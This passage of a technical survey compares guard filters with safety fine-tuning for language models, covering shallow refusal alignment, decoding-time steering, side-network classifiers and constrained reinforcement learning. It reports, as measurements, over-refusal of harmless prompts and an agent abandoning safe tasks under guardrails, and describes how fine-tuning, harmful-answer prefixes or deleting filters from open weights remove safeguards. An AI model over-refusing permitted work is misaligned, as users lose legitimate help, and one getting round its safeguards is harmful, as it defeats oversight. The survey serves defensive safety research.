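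In a chain of model calls, blocking harmful text early can also protect the later calls. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) tested a research agent with 2,200 attacks and counted how many stages of the workflow each one affected. With a guard model and stricter prompt rules, attacks spread to fewer stages, and the share that succeeded fell from 24.0% to 3.7%. The new prompt rules also change the model's input, so these improvements can't be attributed to the guard model alone.

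A guard that examines one step at a time may let an agent reach a dangerous position through a series of actions that each look harmless. In the error analysis in *StepGuard* (2026), 17.5% of the dangers the guard missed involved risk that built up over several steps.

### Two routes to the same answers

There is a good argument that the difference between a filtered model and a retrained one matters little. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims at a known target, the tilted policy derived in the previous section. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as a belief update in which the reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. Training is thus a search for weights that reproduce a distribution already fixed by the reference model, the reward and β.

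Statisticians can also draw samples from a posterior without training anything. Take the earlier model that refuses a dubious request 30% of the time, or 76% after ideal fine-tuning with a β of 0.5. A developer could instead leave the weights frozen and generate 100 answers, of which about 30 would be refusals. Each refusal, with its reward of 1, gets a weight of exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, and each other answer, with a reward of 0, gets a weight of 1. The software then picks one answer at random in proportion to the weights. The chance of picking a refusal is

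30 × 7.39 / (30 × 7.39 + 70) = 76%.

A user who saw only the answers could not tell the two systems apart.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents whose weights the developer cannot access. The method runs several copies of the frozen agent in parallel. A small separate network, trained on the agent's earlier runs, estimates how much reward each copy is still likely to earn. At certain steps, the software drops copies with low estimates and duplicates those with high ones. If the estimates are exact, the results converge on the tilted policy as the number of copies grows.

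In tests on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method outperformed prompting alone. With enough computation, it also outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that updates the weights. The reward was success at the task, so the results support the equivalence in general but do not show that it holds for safety.

Best-of-N sampling, a simpler version of the same idea, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reviews work showing that best-of-N approximates the tilted policy and is competitive with reinforcement learning. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, extend the equivalence to training with a limit on average cost. In their experiments, best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness almost as well as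 fine-tuned models did.

### Where the two routes part

The equivalence is exact only with unlimited samples. With fewer, the frozen model in the example refuses less often than the ideally trained one.

| System | Answers generated per prompt | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 1 | 30% |
| Frozen model, reweighted | 2 | 46% |
| Frozen model, reweighted | 4 | 61% |
| Frozen model, reweighted | 10 | 71% |
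| Frozen model, reweighted | No limit | 76% |
| Ideally trained model | 1 | 76% |

With ten times the computation per answer, the frozen model is still five points short. Training adds no computation per answer, so it uses less computation overall if enough people use the model. Token-by-token steering avoids generating many complete answers but only approximates the tilted policy. Training is also approximate, because it stops after a limited number of steps and the network may not be able to represent the target.

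A larger difference appears when someone removes the filter. If an outsider obtains both sets of weights and runs them directly, the trained model complies with the dubious request 24% of the time and the frozen one 70%. This is the normal situation for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deleting the code that prevents harmful uses among the ways to remove safeguards from such models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that controls on inputs and outputs cannot constrain users who have direct access to the weights.

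Further fine-tuning can undo safety training, but a provider's filter keeps running when a customer fine-tunes the hosted model. People who fine-tune a downloaded copy, however, need not run any filter. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes guard models as useful in deployment but unable to prevent such changes to the weights. It also cites evidence that answers that pass a model's safeguards can be used as training data to draw harmful abilities out of a model.

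Both routes depend on a score that may be wrong. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) distinguishes the ideal policy, defined by the true reward, from the sampler, which uses only an estimate of that reward. Suppose the estimate mistakenly gives its highest score to a harmful answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-N returns this answer whenever it is among the N candidates. That happens 0.1% of the time with one sample, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, so more computation makes the result worse.

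Training on the same faulty score also pushes the policy towards the harmful answer. A filter's operator can correct the error by replacing the score before the next answer, but a model trained on that score needs retraining, and every copy already in circulation keeps the error.

### Judging the system or the model

Ball and Haupt argue that developers should judge and train the generator and the filter as one system. As an answer's risk score rises, showing it becomes less valuable and refusing it becomes more valuable. The two values are equal at a well-chosen threshold, where the system does worst because the filter's decision is least reliable. A clearly unsafe draft can therefore be better for the system than a borderline one, since the filter will catch it.

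*InfAlign* (2024) gives this view some mathematical support. It shows that the best training reward generally depends on how the software will select answers afterwards. A model trained to perform best on its own may therefore not be the best component for a particular system.

In one experiment, Ball and Haupt rewarded the model for clearly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts. The number of answers the filter blocked rose from 33 to 305 for the largest model. The experiment failed by Ball and Haupt's own standard, because the filter missed some of the more explicit answers and the system became more harmful and less helpful. Someone concerned with the model itself would have objected even if the filter had caught every harmful answer.

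Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that most safety measures act on outputs and leave the model's internal representations and capabilities largely unchanged. They credit this point to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

In the survey itself, Casper and colleagues are more guarded. They say that RLHF seems to improve average performance, but that its effect on worst-case behaviour is unclear and that biases from pretraining can persist through it. They also note that rejection sampling or best-of-N could replace the reinforcement learning step, and they recommend several layers of protection that fail in different ways. All of this is compatible with using a filter as one of the layers.

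Casper made the stronger claim later that year in a forum essay, *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*. The essay argues that fine-tuning rewards or corrects a model's outward behaviour rather than its inner knowledge, so it does little to make the model forget harmful capabilities. As evidence, it cites jailbreaks that recover those capabilities and studies in which brief further training undid a model's refusals.

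This criticism also applies to ordinary safety fine-tuning. The tilted policy multiplies every probability by a positive number, so any answer the reference model can give remains possible after ideal KL-penalised training. In the running example, lowering β to 0.1 reduces compliance to about one answer in 10,000, but no positive β brings it to zero. These critics care about the difference between making harmful behaviour less likely and removing the ability behind it.

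O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model does not learn it. They quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. Removing knowledge after training has its own limits. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), a model may reconstruct a deleted capability by combining harmless facts it still knows.

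Dutt and colleagues also argue formally that a filter with a limited number of queries cannot eliminate harm while harmful answers remain possible. In a simple case, a filter samples q answers and must return one of them. If each has a 30% chance of being harmful, all q are harmful with probability 0.3^q, which is never zero. But with 16 samples this probability is about four in a billion, and a filter that is allowed to refuse avoids even that risk.

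The mere possibility of harmful answers therefore implies very little remaining risk in this case. The much higher rates that Dutt and colleagues measured more likely reflect how poorly their filters, most of which relied on simple textual cues, recognised harm. Their stronger argument, which draws on work in cryptography, is that a fast filter may be unable to recognise harmful content hidden in a text, even when a more powerful model can extract it. This limit on detection would matter even if everyone agreed to judge only the complete system.

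### Direct comparisons

Few studies measure the same language model with and without its filter. Two that do are Sharma and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). In the 2026 study, attacks written in fluent language succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model and 3% of the time when a guard model with 8 billion parameters was added, with 300 attempts in each case. Of the six other safeguards tested, five made no clear difference and one lowered the success rate to 65%. The 74% rate measures how the underlying policy responds to these attacks, and adding the guard did not change that response.

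Such comparisons also depend on how researchers treat missing grades. The automated grader sometimes returned no grade, most often when an attack had succeeded. Of 197 ungraded answers to the fluent attacks, 152 turned out to be harmful. Counting all 197 as safe would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence that let answers through. The guard model's rate would have stayed the same, because it blocked almost everything before grading, so the comparison would have understated how much harm the guard prevented.

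For agents, *StepGuard* has a good design for isolating the guard's effect, because it changes only the guard and keeps the agent model, tasks and tools fixed. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares a coding agent with and without a set of 15 guardrails, in 300 runs over 100 tasks. Three reviewers judged whether the guardrails had prevented abnormal actions or introduced new ones. In 55 runs, the intervention left harmless work unfinished, mainly because the agent gave up on tasks it could still have completed safely.

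The reviewers assessed the effect of each run as a whole, so their assessments do not separate dangerous actions that the guardrails blocked from those that the agent never proposed because earlier feedback had changed its context. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record every proposed action before the guardrails act and compare that record with one from the same agent running without them.

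## Can a filter restore safety that fine-tuning has eroded?

Many deployed models are fine-tuned copies of a model that had safety training. When a hospital or a bank trains such a model further on its own documents, the resulting model often refuses fewer harmful requests, even if the documents contain nothing harmful. A filter can bring the rate of harmful answers to plainly worded requests back to its original level or lower, but it doesn't change the weakened policy.

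### How much safety fine-tuning removes

Several teams have measured the loss of safety in small open models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary tasks. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. Both teams sent the fine-tuned models harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. They used no filter, so their results describe the underlying policy.

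| Model | Fine-tuned on | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | Qi and colleagues |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Dialogue summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% | Qi and colleagues |
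| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.0% | 23.7% | Bach and Tran |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 1.4% | 13.8% | Bach and Tran |

The two teams used different judges, so their rates are not directly comparable. Within each team's results, the loss of safety depends heavily on the model and the data. Training on dialogue summaries badly weakened Llama-2's safety but barely affected Gemma's.

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) found an even wider range with LLaMA-3-8B. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The rate was 0.8% after fine-tuning the model to classify news articles and 85.6% after fine-tuning it on OpenHermes, a general collection of instructions and answers.

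Deliberately harmful data erodes safety much faster. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Qi and colleagues attribute much of this fragility to "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

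The team tested how much these openings matter by starting the answers of a model that had no safety training with them. The pretrained Llama-2-7B normally answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the software began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary writing, people who apologise and decline rarely go on to comply, and the model had learned this pattern in pretraining.

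The reverse also worked. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Given 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. The KL divergence between the chat model and the pretrained one was large at the start of harmful answers and much smaller later.

Standard safety training gives a model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals do not start them with harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never goes on to write text that the reward model would penalise.

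This also helps explain why fine-tuning undoes refusals so quickly. Training penalises each target token by the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose a safety-trained model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as the first token of a harmful answer, and gives each later token 0.5. The penalty is 6.9 for "Sure" and 0.7 for each later token. Fine-tuning therefore corrects the opening most strongly, which is where most of the safety training took effect. Qi and colleagues measured this pattern when they fine-tuned on harmful data.

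### Borrowing probabilities from a safer model

If the opening largely determines the rest of the answer, a filter may need to correct only the first few tokens. One way to correct them is to run a safer model beside the deployed one and combine their next-token probabilities.

The idea comes from work on toxic language. In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues steered a model with an "expert" trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. With a safe and an unsafe model in those roles, the new probability of token y is

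π(y) · (π_safe(y) / π_unsafe(y))^w / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a tilted policy whose score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two helper models' probabilities. The comparison between the helpers replaces a learned safety value.

SafeDecoding (2024), by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, needs only one helper. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, describe how it works. Developers fine-tune a copy of the deployed model to be safer, and the software then moves the deployed model's probabilities towards those of the copy:

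π(y) + m · (π_safe(y) − π(y)).

The mixing weight m sets how far the token probabilities move toward the safer model's. At 0.5 the result is a plain average of the two models' distributions, and at 1 it is the safer model's own distribution. SafeDecoding uses only tokens that rank highly under both models, and it mixes the distributions only for the first few tokens of the answer.

Suppose a fine-tuned model is about to answer a harmful request, and only three first tokens are possible.

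| Token | Deployed model | Safe model | Unsafe model | Average, m = 0.5 | Ratio, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 70% | 5% | 60% | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| Sorry | 10% | 85% | 15% | 47.5% | 80.4% |
| The | 20% | 10% | 25% | 15.0% | 11.3% |

Using the ratio has an advantage over averaging when the helpers are small models with limited knowledge. If both helpers give a token the same probability, their ratio is 1 and the deployed model's preference doesn't change. Averaging always moves the probabilities towards the helper's, even on a maths problem the helper can't solve.

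*SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pair, a small base model and a version of it fine-tuned for safety. The divergence between their output distributions determines how strongly the method steers the larger model. The paper reports success rates close to zero for a wide range of jailbreaks. It also reports generation up to 1.5 times faster when combined with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

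In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues instead steer the deployed model away from an unsafe one. They first add a vector, calculated from harmful questions with safe answers, to the deployed model's activations. They also fine-tune a related model on harmful answers and use it to lower the probabilities of tokens associated with harm. With both techniques, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests fell from 49.1% to 3.6%. The vector alone reduced the rate to 23.6% and the unsafe model alone to 5.5%, so the unsafe model contributed most of the improvement.

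The 49.1% starting rate is surprising because Qi and colleagues measured less than 2% for the same model on the same requests. The two teams used different judges and prompts, which can evidently change a harmfulness rate more than many filters do. Also, Banerjee and colleagues were strengthening a standard chat model, not repairing one damaged by further fine-tuning.

### Transferring deeper refusals

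A safer helper can also supply a property the deployed model never had. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on "safety recovery examples", answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. After this training, the model continued a five-token harmful opening 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng gave the same kind of training to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and used it to steer larger models. Simple mixing did not work well because a high mixing weight damaged the large model's mathematical ability and a low one left it unsafe. They therefore made the filter switch between two rules depending on how well the models agreed.

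The small model drafts tokens, and the combined system accepts or rejects them. After every seven tokens, the system calculates the share it accepted. This share is usually high on harmless requests, so the system chooses among tokens that both models favour, or follows the large model if that model's top choices are not among them. On harmful requests the share often falls, because the small model tends to refuse while the large one tends to comply. The system then allows tokens that either model favours and gives the small model more weight.

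With a ten-token harmful opening, this reduced harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 33.0% to 3.6%, while SafeDecoding left the rate at 33.9%. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%. Generation was also 11% faster. However, the small model weakened mathematical ability somewhat, lowering Llama-2-13B-Chat's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 32.3% to 26.5%.

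### Mixing models with different vocabularies

Mixing methods normally need both models to use the same vocabulary, because they add or compare probabilities token by token. This is a problem for companies whose specialist model comes from a different family than the best available safe model. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) solves this by translating tokens through ordinary text.

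At each step, the software takes the safe model's 50 most likely tokens, converts each to text, and encodes that text with the deployed model's vocabulary. About 88% of the tokens become a single token there. For these, the software calculates

(1 − m) · π(y) + m · π_safe(y),

which is SafeDecoding's formula with the terms rearranged. It drops the tokens that break into several pieces and rescales the rest. The default value of m is 0.5.

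The software uses this mixture to start three candidate answers with different first tokens, and usually extends each to about six tokens. The deployed model then completes all three on its own. A small language model rates how harmful the answers are, and the user gets the one rated least harmful.

Chawla and colleagues tested three specialist models and a pretrained model, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safe model each time. The table shows how often the answers contained a standard refusal phrase. AdvBench consists of direct requests, and WildJailbreak of longer ones that disguise their purpose.

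| Deployed model | AdvBench, no filter | AdvBench, filtered | WildJailbreak, no filter | WildJailbreak, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% | 91.7% | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% | 94.8% | 42.7% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.2% | 80.6% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 17.5% | 94.4% | 13.3% | 19.7% |

The filter largely restored refusals of direct requests but had little effect on disguised ones. The finance model's refusals on WildJailbreak fell, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to a change in wording, since some of the safe model's refusals use phrases that are not on their list of refusal phrases. But correct responses, as scored by the benchmark's own judge, also fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%. They also note that mixing covers only the opening of an answer, so it can miss harm that emerges later.

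The filter also passes on the safe model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. With pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. On another set of difficult but harmless requests, the filtered system refused 22.3% and the guard classifier LlamaGuard refused about 34.5%, though LlamaGuard caught more harmful requests.

Forcing a fixed opening onto every answer did about as well as the full method. With it, the model refused 97.7% of AdvBench prompts and 23.7% of the difficult harmless prompts. The fixed opening required about twice as much computation as ordinary generation, while ALIGNBEAM with three candidates required about five times as much. The strong result for such a simple method supports Qi and colleagues' account of how much the first tokens matter.

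However, a safe opening does not always lead to a safe answer. With about six mixed tokens, DeepSeek-Math often refused and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a code model fine-tuned on malicious code. The model gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 90% for 32 harmful requests, but in 22 of those cases it refused and then provided harmful content. A pretrained model has learned that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, but fine-tuning can weaken this tendency too.

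Chawla and colleagues conclude that safety is not an intrinsic property of a model's weights, because a separate model can provide it during generation. Their results support this for the filtered system, but without the safe model, pretrained Llama-3.1-8B still refuses only 17.5% of the AdvBench requests.

### Generating a side network for each model

HyperSafe checks the prompt instead of steering the answer. A small "side network" attached to the fine-tuned model reads the model's activations and scores each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the software returns a refusal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

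Aliev and colleagues train a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, to produce the side network for each fine-tuned model. One hypernetwork serves all fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Training each side network separately would require harmful examples and a new training run every time.

To train the hypernetwork, the team first fine-tunes the base model separately on 18 datasets. It then freezes each fine-tuned model and trains a side network for it, using about 7,000 harmful prompts and ordinary prompts from that model's own task. The hypernetwork learns from these 18 pairs to generate the side network when given a description of the fine-tuned model.

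The paper calls this description an activation fingerprint. To produce it, the software runs 50 prompts from the new task through the model, averages the activations at each layer, and separates each average into a direction and a magnitude, because fine-tuning can change either. The hypernetwork uses the full fingerprint to generate the weights of a 12-layer side network. Each side layer receives activations from one layer of the main model, combined with the output of the previous side layer.

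Generating a side network takes less than a minute on one GPU and needs no further training. The side network has 3–4% as many parameters as the main model. The team tested the method on 12 datasets, each time with a hypernetwork not trained on that dataset. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Test prompts | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no side network | Fine-tuned, with side network |
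|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

The highest rate for any model with a side network was 0.7%. The filtered systems were therefore safer on these prompts than the models had been before fine-tuning.

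HyperSafe never changes the main model's weights, so removing the side network brings back the rates in the "no side network" column. For the LLaMA-3 model trained on OpenHermes, the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench would rise from 0.0% back to 85.6%.

Leaving the weights alone helped preserve accuracy. Aliev and colleagues also tested OneShot, which repairs the weights by fine-tuning on a single safety example. It cut LLaMA-3's harmful answers on BeaverTails to 0.7%, and because the repair is in the weights, it remains wherever the model is used. But average accuracy on the 12 tasks fell from 69.3% to 54.0%, compared with 68.5% for HyperSafe. On ARC, a science quiz, OneShot reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 18.8%.

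Some of HyperSafe's losses are larger than its average. LLaMA-3's score fell by 3.5 percentage points on the news task and 3.4 points on Dolly, a set of general instructions. The side network can affect these scores only by refusing a prompt, so the losses are false interventions. Measuring only the rate of harmful answers can miss this problem. In a test on four tasks, removing one part of the training that taught the side network to recognise safe prompts cut average accuracy from 61.6% to 48.9%, while harmful answers fell from 0.1% to 0.0%.

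The team tested direct harmful requests, but not jailbreaks or harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its comparison with Llama Guard 4, a separate guard classifier with 12 billion parameters, is also hard to interpret. The paper reports miss rates for Llama Guard of 6.5% on AdvBench and 53.6% on BeaverTails. These appear to count all prompts that the guard failed to flag, including some the fine-tuned model would have refused anyway, while HyperSafe's rates count only harmful answers.

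A side network generated for a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices, also worked on a version whose weights had all been fine-tuned. It reduced that version's harmful answers from 14.6% to 0.1%. Much of what the side network detects may therefore be common to different fine-tuned versions of a model rather than specific to one.

### Harmful requests remain recognisable

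HyperSafe depends on a fine-tuned model's activations still containing information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues tested for this information in three coding models. They fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, then trained linear probes on the models' activations to distinguish 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 harmless ones.

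The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The team trained separate probes for each layer and tested them on requests held out from training. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

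After harmful fine-tuning, AUC in the later layers stayed above 0.97 for all three models, close to its original value. In a separate test, the fine-tuned models complied with 97.0% to 98.5% of harmful requests. The fine-tuning had largely destroyed their refusals but left intact the information a filter would need to identify the requests.

Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so they caution that the results show harmfulness remains linearly decodable, not that the original safety mechanism is intact. A probe can also use information that doesn't affect the model's answer. And if the harmful requests contained different words from the harmless ones, the probe could separate them partly by vocabulary.

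### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to prevent the damage instead of filtering the result. The protection is then part of the underlying policy, so it remains when someone runs the model without a filter.

Qi and colleagues slow down changes to the first five tokens of each answer. Their method multiplies the usual training signal for each token by

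2 / (1 + (π(y) / π_ref(y))^β),

where π_ref is the model before fine-tuning. The multiplier is 1 when the two models agree and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. If a token has become ten times as likely, the multiplier is 0.02 when β is 2 and 0.89 when β is 0.1. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so later parts of the answer could change almost freely.

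For Llama-2 trained on dialogue summaries, this reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2% and barely affected the quality of the summaries. When the model was fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples, it reduced the rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. Performance dropped more on maths problems, where accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Bach and Tran protect particular words instead of positions. Their method, safety token regularization, uses words that are common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot". During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty equal to

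weight × Σ (original logit − new logit)²

for these words at every position, averaged over the length of the text. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. Keeping one logit fixed does not fix the token's probability, because the scores of other tokens can still rise.

The method nevertheless worked well. For Llama-2 trained on Alpaca, protecting only "I" reduced harmful answers from 23.7% to 2.9%. After training on 100 highly harmful examples, the rate was 0.0% with this protection and 62.3% without it. For LLaMA-3, protecting both "I" and "cannot" reduced the rate from 47.3% to 4.0%, below the original model's 12.7%. Bach and Tran still warn that constraints on individual tokens may not be enough for comprehensive safety.

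Tian and colleagues designed SafeHold to protect the whole refusal, because their models often refused and then complied. Before a customer's fine-tuning begins, the provider chooses eight harmful prompts and writes one standard refusal. Each update adds two penalties to the customer's training objective. One keeps the first-token probabilities close to the original model's, and the other trains the model to produce the complete refusal.

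The team fine-tuned five models on harmful data and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. The table shows the average share of successful attacks.

| Training | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original models, before harmful fine-tuning | 52.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1% |
| First-token probabilities protected | 71.9% |
| Complete refusal trained | 43.3% |
| Both, as in SafeHold | 23.1% |

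Training the complete refusal helped more than protecting the first token, and combining the two worked best, though nearly a quarter of attacks still succeeded. That rate is well below the original models' 52.0%, so SafeHold added safety training as well as preserving the safety the models already had.

All three methods require control over the training run. A provider that fine-tunes models for customers can enforce them, but someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune without them. A provider that receives a finished model can no longer use them and has to choose between repairing the weights and adding a filter.

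## How does safe reinforcement learning keep task reward and cost apart?

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to do a task well while keeping some measured harm below a limit. The reward measures how well the policy does the task, and a separate cost measures the harm. Most of the methods come from robotics, where the cost might count collisions. For language models, a learned cost model can score the harm.

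### Rewards, costs and a budget

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities for the next state, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget d. The aim is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J(π) is the expected total reward of a run under the policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. Most versions multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less.

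Suppose an agent makes one choice per run, and its average cost must not exceed 0.2. A risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, while a safe action has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is p. Average reward grows with p, so the best policy within the limit takes the risky action 20% of the time, for an average reward of 6.8.

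This policy has to choose at random, because an agent that always made the same choice could stay within the budget only by taking the safe action every time, for a reward of 6. Larger problems need little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on long-run average costs and finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states.

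### Why a fixed penalty is a weaker tool

Developers could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of cost and train on the resulting score. With a penalty of 3, the risky action is worth 7, so the agent always takes it and incurs five times the permitted cost. With a penalty of 5, the risky action is worth 5, so the agent never takes it. With a penalty of exactly 4, both actions are worth 6 and every policy ties, including the one that always takes the risk. No fixed penalty singles out the 20% policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, points out that, in general, knowing the right penalty in advance does not guarantee recovering the best policy.

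A KL penalty like the one in language model fine-tuning would break the tie. If the reference policy takes the risky action half the time and β is 1, a cost penalty of 5.39 makes the trained policy take it 20% of the time. But the developer would have to find that penalty, and it changes with β, the reference policy and the rewards.

That search can require a lot of training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a network in which at least half the weights had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. Small changes in a penalty can also have large effects. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs,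 and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Anyone can check whether a system meets a budget of 0.2, and raising the budget to 0.3 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 5 to 4.5 also weakens the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences a developer is willing to trade away.

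### The Lagrangian method step by step

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with a multiplier, λ, that changes during training. It works with the expression

J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),

which the policy tries to raise and λ tries to lower. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The current policy generates a batch of runs, and the software estimates their average reward and cost.
2. The software adjusts the policy's weights to increase reward minus λ times cost.
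3. It adds α · (J_C(π) − d) to λ, where α is a small step size, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative.

λ therefore rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the limit.

In the example, suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.6, and the policy adapts fully in every round. For nine rounds the agent always takes the risky action. Its cost is 0.8 over budget, so λ rises by 0.48 each round and reaches 4.32. The risky action is now worth 5.68, so the agent switches to the safe one. Its cost is then 0.2 under budget, so λ falls by 0.12 per round until it drops below 4 and the agent returns to the risky action.

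After that, λ moves between 3.96 and 4.44, and the agent takes the risky action in one round out of five. Its average reward is 6.8. The best policy takes the risk equally often and earns the same average reward. With smaller steps, λ settles closer to 4, which is the rate at which the best possible reward rises with the limit. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore raise that reward by 0.4.

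The policy in any single round, however, is still entirely risky or entirely safe. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a very similar problem with two actions and finds that only the slower of the two updates converges. If λ changes slowly, it settles at the right value while the policy keeps switching between extremes, whereas a slowly changing policy settles at the right mixture. Yet according to the post, nearly all the papers that use two speeds make λ the slow one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add that convergence proofs have also relied on a slow λ, so training may pass through many policies that break the limit before λ is large enough to enforce it.

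### Damping the oscillation

The reason for the swings is easy to derive. Let e be the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, which is p − 0.2 in the example. If the policy changes gradually, p moves at a rate of η · (4 − λ), where η is the policy's learning rate, and λ moves at a rate of α · e. Together these give

e″ = −ηα · e,

where e″ is the acceleration of e. A weight on a frictionless spring obeys the same equation, so the cost keeps swinging above and below the budget.

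Stooke and colleagues made λ respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated one. Adding a term K · e to λ changes the equation to

e″ = −ηα · e − ηK · e′,

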